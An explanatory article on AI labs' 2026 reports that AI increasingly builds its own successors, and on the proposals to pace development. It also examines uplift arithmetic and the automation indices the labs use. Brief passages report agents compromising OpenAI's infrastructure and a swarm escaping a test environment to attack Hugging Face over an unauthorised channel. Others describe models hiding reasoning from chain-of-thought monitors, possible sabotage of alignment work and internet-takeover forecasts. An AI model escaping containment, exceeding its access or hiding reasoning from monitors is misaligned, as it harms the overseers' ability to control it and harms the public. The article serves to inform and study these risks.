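# AI labs' warnings that AI is speeding up its own development, and the proposals to slow it down

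## What it means for AI to speed up its own development

To build a new AI model, people come up with ideas for improving on the last one, write code, run experiments, and train the model on large amounts of data. Research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of this work. The most capable general models at a given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier labs. In 2026, both companies said publicly that their models do a growing share of the work on the next ones, and the heads of several labs asked for limits on the pace of AI development.

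The trend points towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI. People use the term loosely. A Reuters explainer in TimesLIVE applies it to systems that improve themselves with little or no human help, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without any human help. Under this stricter definition, called full RSI here, each version of Claude (Anthropic's model) would build the next with no person involved, as described in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

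An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Given a bug report, for example, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute takes chips, electricity and money, so labs ration it.

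### How a frontier model is made

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a cleaner dataset or a new way to reward good answers, and someone has to choose which ones get scarce compute. Agents can suggest ideas, and some are good. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and showed its models only the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time. On a second set of moments, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models came out ahead only about 20% of the time. TimesLIVE describes a Princeton-led study in which leading agents managed the engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports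 that high-level planning is a minimal fraction of what the company's agents write, and that people still set the priorities.

Agents write most of the code that turns ideas into software. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. People still decide what the code is for. An engineer gives the agent a goal, the agent finds a method, and the engineer reviews the result. An automated reviewer also reads each proposed change.

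Before a lab commits a large training run to an idea, researchers test it in small experiments. Anthropic says that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, and in April 2026 the company published a more ambitious trial. It gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A problem with a numerical score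 is also close to the easiest kind for an agent to work on.

Pretraining comes next. It is the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. People decide which of the tested improvements go into the run and how much compute it gets. Once the run starts, engineers watch for faults and bring failed machines back online. Agents do this work well. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days.

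In reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Agents write code for these runs and increasingly monitor them, but people decide when to stop them. On 20 July 2026, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the software service it used to train its models. It then paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy.

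Throughout this work, researchers write evaluations to measure what the model can do and check for signs of poor alignment, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. An agent can run a test and even grade it, as Claude does for Anthropic's records of its own coding sessions. Somebody still has to decide how bad a result must be before it matters. At OpenAI, people also still decide whether to scale a system up, pause it or, as the last step, release it.

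### A ladder of automation

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, breaks AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current systems automate each, on a scale from 0 to 5. O\*NET is the database that economists use to split American jobs into tasks. The scale yields four successive levels of automation.

| Rung | What the AI does | What people do | Level on Epoch AI's scale |
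|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Looks things up, drafts snippets, speeds up parts of a task | Drive the work and review everything | 1–2 |
| Set tasks under direction | Does large chunks of a task | Direct closely, make the calls, join the pieces | 3 |
| Leading under supervision | Completes most of a task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve | 4 |
| Full RSI | Designs, trains and tests its successor | Nothing the loop depends on | 5 on every task the loop needs |

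The labs are in the middle of the ladder. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, also working under supervision, by March 2028. Anthropic rates itself on Epoch AI's scale, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development but does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

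Level 5 on one task is far from full RSI. An agent might find crashed training jobs, fix them and deploy the repairs unsupervised, but the lab would still need people to decide what to train. The ladder also assumes that AI systems will do research roughly as people do. Epoch AI concedes that future systems may progress quite differently, in which case a list of human tasks would not capture their progress.

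### How a gain in one model reaches the next

Anthropic asks each model it releases to make the code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of tests. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

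As a hypothetical example of such a gain in real training, suppose a pretraining run would take 100 days, and an agent rewrites the code so that every training step takes a fifth less time. The lab can finish in 80 days, or it can keep the 100 days and fit in a quarter more training steps on the same chips. The successor therefore arrives earlier or is more capable. If it is also a better programmer, the lab can have it look for further savings in the improved code and use them to train the next model. This second round is harder because the easy savings have gone, so the loop keeps its speed only if the successor's extra skill makes up for the extra difficulty.

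Anthropic's test gives every model the same task, so the rise in the speed-up from 3 times to 52 times shows that newer models are better at optimising a given piece of code, but not how much they could add to code that their predecessors had already improved. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that nobody should read it as a speed-up of real training.

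### Three claims that people run together

"AI is building AI" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that AI does much of the development work, that AI makes progress faster, or that faster progress produces AI that speeds up progress further.

The easiest thing to count is the share of the work that AI does. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Some of the work would never have been done without AI, so the human labour it would have required doesn't show how much further ahead a lab is. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors at Anthropic, which the engineer in charge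 estimated would have taken four years of human labour.

How much agents speed up a project depends on the work they leave to people. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and agents take over 80 days' worth of the work and do it ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents were instantaneous, the 20 human days would limit the speedup to 5 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once agents wrote so much of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model based on the same factors: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Compute is another bottleneck. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher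 in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but its supply of compute had also grown, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

Uplift is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. An individual researcher's uplift can differ from the whole company's. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, notes that eight times more code does not mean eight times more research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues reject the assumptions behind this estimate. For the company as a whole, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*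 (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

AI research could accelerate substantially before AI does all of it. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for missing this possibility.

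The speed-up feeds on itself only if the pace keeps rising because each new model is a better researcher than the last. A lab that doubles its speed and stays there has sped up without starting such a loop. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's concern that the gains could start to compound. Comparing two periods cannot show that they have, although METR also judged that AI's contribution was growing over time, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

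### From Good's "explosion" to the fear of a fast loop

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever needed to make, Good added, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Much of the present argument is about that condition. Good himself wanted the machine built, and he opened the paper by claiming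 that human survival depends on building it early.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast Good's argument as a question about returns, namely how fast intelligence grows when a system reinvests it in making more intelligence. For a long time nobody could test any answer, because programs that played chess or recognised images contributed nothing to their own development. Language models changed that by helping with implementation. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation, which coding agents later became good at, took most of the time.

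People fear a fast loop mainly because it may move faster than humans can oversee it. Someone has to read the code, study how a new model behaves in tests and decide whether to continue. If agents produce work faster than people can check it, the lab must either wait or let software do the checking. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor screens every action before it runs, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. Fifty may be enough if the filters work, but this means the people in charge depend on the filters.

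Anthropic thinks that the rare misalignment in today's models might also compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or tamper with the training of later models. Automation might also help with safety, since a system that can do AI research can do alignment research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building such a system, but says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full RSI. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance.

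This has led to proposals to slow down, which take two forms. Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of capability gains without stopping development. A pause halts a defined activity, such as training or release, for a time or until some condition is met. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced one of each on 30 November 2026. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will also not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety and security staff may use it immediately.

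## Reading the warnings: what the labs have said and what they have not

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which makes a factual claim, a forecast and a demand. He wrote that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it plays a growing part in building its next generation. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that labs must slow how fast they improve their models.

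It helps to separate the factual claim, the forecast and the demand because each can fail on its own. Measurements can confirm or refute the factual claim. Nobody can check the forecast yet, but readers can examine its assumptions. The demand can't be true or false, but a reader who accepts both the factual claim and the forecast might still reject it, for instance because they think rivals would carry on regardless.

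Amodei attributes the speed-up in AI development to AI itself, but the labs do not agree about the cause. In an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the acceleration OpenAI saw in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Both men may be right, since Amodei was writing about the whole industry and Pachocki about one company. They may also be dividing up a joint effect differently. If extra chips help only because agents can run the extra experiments, one can credit either the chips or the agents. Lab leaders' statements are better evidence of the speed-up than of its cause, because a lab can see its own progress directly, but none has run a company-wide comparison to learn how fast it would have progressed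 without AI.

Amodei's forecast that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet is conditional. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Exame, citing METR's investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the attack. Amodei imagined a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned, and wrote that it "could be capable" of the takeover. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) shortened this to a warning that rogue swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. Amodei actually expects swarms to gain this ability between March and September 2027, and an attack would also require the labs to have failed to fix the misalignment.

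### The statements from June to November

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* came first, in June, and combined the company's figures on Claude's share of the work with the warning about compounding misalignment. In July, employees of competing labs published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking for a way to control the pace of AI development. By the end of the month 1,171 people had signed it, including several who help set that pace. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. So did Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, along with Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

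On 6 September OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, an account of how its researchers use agents, and Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), a more personal and more worried post. OpenAI has mainly checked what its models are doing by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning steps they write out as they work. Pachocki reported that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents. The company has to supervise those messages, and supervision gives a model a reason to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

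Amodei's essay followed six days later. Pachocki's November essay made a more specific proposal. On 30 November, leaders of both companies published again. Amodei (2026) wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The table breaks down all the statements from July onwards.

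| Statement | Fact | Forecast | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, *Pacing the Frontier* | The world has no tools for setting the pace deliberately | Capabilities may accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them | US support for an international effort to develop such tools |
| 6 September, Pachocki | Reading a model's chain of thought is becoming less reliable | Progress could keep its present speed into RSI | Mandatory safety standards and international coordination |
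| 6 September, OpenAI | Agents can do well-defined research tasks under direction | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | A duty on labs to report progress towards RSI |
| 12 September, Amodei | Progress has sped up since the summer, mainly because of AI | A swarm able to take over the internet in 6–12 months | Slower capability gains, with outside evaluators inside the labs |
| 22 November, Pachocki, as told by Exame | OpenAI's speed-up came mainly from research investment and compute | AI may help find improvements to pretraining in 2027 | A shared capability limit until monitoring improves |
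| 30 November, Amodei | AI is overtaking people in one domain after another | Careful developers can make the risks very small | A law that includes limits on speed |
| 30 November, Altman and Brockman for OpenAI | Models get harder to monitor as they get more capable | Even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control | Limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed people's |

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, and a company can set a target without expecting to hit it. The date is in the forecast column only because no other column fits it better.

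Altman and Brockman also give a different reason for slowing down. Amodei and Pachocki want time because safety work is falling behind, so in principle their case weakens as alignment and monitoring improve. Altman and Brockman propose a limit that would apply even if alignment succeeded, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as people gain confidence in safety measures and as their own abilities grow. In the X post accompanying the piece, which NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea, and the details will matter a lot".

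### Where readers go wrong

Most misreadings of these texts turn one kind of claim into a stronger one. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was misread the most. Gold's CNN article, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signatories had urged the US government to slow AI development. The letter actually asked the government to back international work on ways of controlling the pace. It said society "may need the option to buy time", but left open whether anyone should use that option. Some signatories did want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow the race down. But the 1,171 signatures are for the shared text, so they don't show how many signatories agree with Gao.

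OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday changed in a similar way. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presented it as more than three days of research "output". OpenAI had measured effort by converting the time its agents ran into eight-hour days, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless approach adds a full day to the total.

In the same week, a Bloomberg story that ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* reported Pachocki as saying that it won't be long until models can improve themselves without human intervention. He actually wrote that he has "a strong expectation that this speed of progress could be sustained" into RSI, and that systems of the next few years will increasingly drive their own development. He gave no date for the end of human involvement, and spent much of the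 essay on how to keep people in the loop. A number in his November essay could easily be misreported in a similar way. He extrapolated that new capabilities might appear when models score 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's internal test of text prediction, where lower is better and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. As Exame points out, that range is not the limit he wants the labs to adopt, and he does not claim to know what the new capabilities would be.

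When Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen", he meant that AI contributes a growing share of the work. A reader who has Anthropic's strict definition in mind could take him to mean that Claude now builds its successors alone. But one of the five principles in his November essay is a set of speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which suggests he doesn't think it has happened yet. OpenAI is more explicit. Business Standard reports its position that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today.

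Neither company's leadership has asked for a stop. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) ran the news of 30 November under the words "Stop us, please!" and described companies begging to be "slowed down or stopped". But in the essay it was reporting on, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he believes that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although they also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than give up human control to get it.

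### The other labs, and the critics

Leaders of most of the other large labs endorsed Amodei's September essay within a day, though their terms varied considerably. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk has an interest in Anthropic's success even though he runs a competing lab. Musk had proposed in July that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard.

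Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and tied it to his July proposal for an industry-wide standards body. The body would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, so his support for slowing down depends on evidence it would first have to gather. Microsoft's leaders have asked for rules rather than a slower pace. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, backed Hassabis's standards body, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told Axios around the end of November that "there is no path forward without regulation".

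Meta's position is less clear. It declined to comment when Gold asked about the employees' letter, although its chief AI scientist, a vice-president for AI research and its director of alignment and risk had all signed it. In September, Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, listed OpenAI, Google and xAI, but not Meta, as the companies whose leaders had agreed with Amodei within 24 hours.

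The bluntest opposition came from outside the labs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had said in September that Amodei was making a case for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic. Both men object to what Amodei is asking for, but in their reported remarks neither disputes that AI research is speeding up. A company could be right about the speed-up and still propose rules that happen to favour it.

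### Do the labs gain from sounding the alarm?

Still, a lab with a motive to demand rules may also have a motive to exaggerate how much AI is speeding up its own development, since people are unlikely to accept burdensome rules without an alarming reason. Attracting investors is another motive to exaggerate. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that pursues self-improving AI, has raised $650 million, and Inherent, founded by former DeepMind researchers, has raised $50 million, according to The Straits Times. A lab that says its models already help build their successors is describing the kind of work those investors want to fund. Martin wrote in September that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars.

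Investors also react badly to alarm, and AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's September essay. A claim that AI speeds up research promises them growth, while a call to slow down threatens some of that growth, so the essay's effect on a share price depends on which message they believe. Labs also have reasons to understate how much of their research is automated. A lab that admits to heavy automation invites scrutiny from regulators, worries its own staff and shows competitors which methods work. OpenAI treats its progress in predicting text as commercially sensitive, though it decided in November to publish it.

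A motive to exaggerate makes any interested party's claim weaker evidence, but does not make it evidence for the opposite. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is speeding up a lab's research. If the lab would announce a speed-up 90% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there was none, the announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 60%. Suppose instead that announcing a speed-up would hurt the lab, so it would make the announcement 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The reader's estimate should then rise from 50% to about 86%.

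It matters whether a lab has given anything up to act on its warnings. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, but this is the company's own account. The delay to its next pretraining run is more concrete, though it came less than two weeks after Anthropic went public on 19 November. Altman put off OpenAI's listing until 2027 and said it would be unwise to go ahead amid the present safety concerns. How much of a sacrifice that was depends on whether investors were ready to pay. Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, also reports that OpenAI dropped a planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September after the new model did worse in safety tests.

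OpenAI also says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost". It has given no figure for that cost, and its data on an earlier restriction are a reason to treat the claim with some caution. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing capacity used for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, and the total used in the RL work that OpenAI analysed hardly changed. The restriction may therefore have set Astra back considerably but had little effect on the company as a whole.

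Leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after calling for restraint, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by the week of Anthropic's listing, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had two new GPT-6.2 models. These releases are evidence that the labs have not yet slowed down. They are much weaker evidence about whether the labs' warnings are sincere, because a company that fears losing its place to a less careful rival would also keep releasing models.

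Some of the most credible statements are admissions that the labs had little reason to invent. OpenAI disclosed how often people still have to step in to help its agents, which undercuts the idea of an automated researcher. Pachocki reported that the company's main monitoring tool is weakening, which critics and regulators can use against OpenAI. He also said that automation played the smaller part in the year's speed-up. That contradicts the fashionable view, though OpenAI spends so much on chips that it has its own reasons to credit them.

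The history of the demand for a slowdown helps a little in judging motive. OpenAI's leaders suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) that the leading developers could agree to limit the growth of AI capability to a set rate per year. No lab then had a research agent worth advertising, so the proposal can hardly have started as a way to promote one. They also wanted companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold to stay free of licences and audits, which fits poorly with a plan to crush small competitors. Amodei, by contrast, writes that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous ones would behave, and that the evidence of 2026 changed his mind.

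A lab's self-interest is a good reason to give little weight to a number that it chose, measured and published alone, though it doesn't settle whether the number is right. The number should get more weight once someone independent has looked at the records, as METR did before estimating Anthropic's speed-up.

### Warnings from the staff

Employees who resign usually give up more to express their opinion than a chief executive who writes an essay. Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, left in September, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Jon Benton had quit Anthropic shortly before and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reports. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi, so it is hard to argue that he was trying to raise the value of his shares.

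Coxon's central claim was that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed it. Martin's account gives no probability for the claim. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both truthfully say "could", and both might think it reason enough to resign, but a government would be unlikely to respond to them in the same way.

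A person who makes sacrifices for a view is sincere but may still be wrong. Coxon and Hubinger could see how fast Anthropic's research was moving and how its unreleased models behaved. But whether such models will kill everyone by 2030 also depends on what other labs build, how governments react and whether alignment techniques hold up in systems that don't exist yet, and working at Anthropic gives no special knowledge of these.

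Testimony from staff is more useful when it is about things they can observe. Matthew Rahtz, a research engineer at Google, wrote under the July letter that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities. He was one of 76 signatories who added a comment. People who feel strongly are more likely to comment, so the comments probably make the labs' staff look more worried than they are on average. In late November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen write that Amodei's essay of 30 November confirmed part of this reporting, namely that Anthropic had pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models.

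## Checking the labs' own figures

The share of code that AI writes is the most familiar measure of research automation. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged to production in May 2026, meaning those added to the software the company runs. Its leaders have also put the share at 90% or more, but Anthropic says this estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which researchers often use once and discard. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other software generated part of the remainder.

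Disputes about how much code AI writes, such as the one over Anthropic's, can't be settled until both sides say which code they mean. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, several articles reported him as saying that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded that this was probably untrue.

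Even an agreed percentage measures only how work is divided between people and AI. To measure output, Anthropic counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 when agents could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its 2024 level. The timing is fair evidence that agents caused the rise, but Anthropic concedes that the multiple almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Activity has also surged on GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software. It recorded about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025 and was on pace for 14 billion in 2026, but the amount of useful software being made probably hasn't grown nearly as much.

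Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a coding session without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded. The rate understates progress if engineers give Claude harder problems as the models improve. If they stop checking the work closely, sessions with unnoticed mistakes may be counted as successes.

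### From a share of code to an uplift

Suppose coding takes 30% of research time and agents make it ten times faster. The coding then takes 3% of the original total, and the other 70% takes as long as before. The whole job takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so research goes only 1/0.73 = 1.37 times faster, even if agents write all of the lab's code.

Amdahl's law gives the general formula. If agents speed up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

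uplift = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of research time that agents speed up | Uplift if they do it 3 times faster | Uplift if they do it 10 times faster | Uplift if they do it instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 56% | 1.60 | 2.02 | 2.27 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

To double the pace of research, agents must do about 56% of the work ten times faster, or 75% of it three times faster. If they help with less than half of the work, they can't double the pace, however fast they are. The share of work they speed up therefore matters more than how much they speed it up. In the 30% example, once coding is ten times faster, making it ten times faster again raises the uplift only from 1.37 to 1.42. The researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 said that implementation took most of their time, so agents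 could double the pace of research if they sped up all of the implementation work.

Engineers may not work much faster when Claude writes most of their code, because somebody has to review it. For example, an engineer might spend three hours of a ten-hour day writing code. If Claude writes 80% of that code, the engineer spends 0.6 hours writing the rest, plus perhaps an hour reviewing Claude's work. The same day's work then takes 8.6 hours instead of ten, an uplift of about 1.16.

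Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but in practice the list changes as coding gets faster. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to judge which problems matter, people can spend their time setting direction while Claude does the rest, so each person steers far more work than before. This objection is reasonable, and it means the table can understate the gain. But the extra projects are mostly ones the lab had thought less worthwhile, and they compete for the same compute. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, so choosing among them is becoming the slow part.

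Better data would replace the guesses in this calculation. Epoch AI suggests using its list of the tasks that make up AI research to survey researchers about their uplift on each kind of task. The survey and a record of how long each task takes would together supply both *p* and *s*.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover research as a whole, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Anthropic's own models review internal work records, including Slack messages, and use Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale to rate how much of each piece of work AI did. Anthropic calls level 3 "collaborates" and level 4 "leads". Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or 4.

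Campbell (2026) sensibly puts "leads" in quotation marks in the headline *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A person who leads a project usually decides its purpose, but Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it does most of a task under supervision, as a competent junior employee would.

An index that counts the work above a threshold can also rise sharply when the underlying ability has grown only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude could do about 60% of a typical task by itself in February and 75% in August, and that the raters treat anything above 70% as "most of a task". Claude's contribution has grown by a quarter, but the index rises much more because the typical task has crossed the threshold. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore good evidence that Claude does more than it did, but it doesn't reliably show how much more.

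The share of work that Claude leads also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If Claude leads in repairing crashed jobs, plotting results and writing test code, while people choose the next pretraining recipe, then Claude leads three of the four tasks. But those three might account for a tenth of the work's total effect on the next model.

Having Claude rate the work is practical because nobody could read all the records by hand, but Claude may share the blind spots of the model it is rating. For instance, it may accept an agent's confident summary of its work without checking it. The index may also change when Anthropic switches to a newer rater, even if the work hasn't changed. Anthropic could test for both problems by having people label a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by running old records through each new rater.

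Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. Zvi quotes the projection approvingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The values for February (1%) and August (26%) alone cannot support a date, because a straight line through them gives 51% for February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve gives 92%. Even 100% at level 4 would not be full RSI, because level 4 still has a human supervisor.

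Anthropic published measures of oversight and compute along with the index, and these need the same care. According to Mint, an automated monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. The low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour, and only a test with planted misbehaviour could show which. Anthropic also reported that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. Both figures come from one week in July.

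### Scores on set tasks

Anthropic's training-code test avoids some of these problems because the task stays the same and the results are timed. The rise from about 3 times to about 52 times still needs careful reading, and Anthropic advises readers to compare models rather than focus on the multiple itself.

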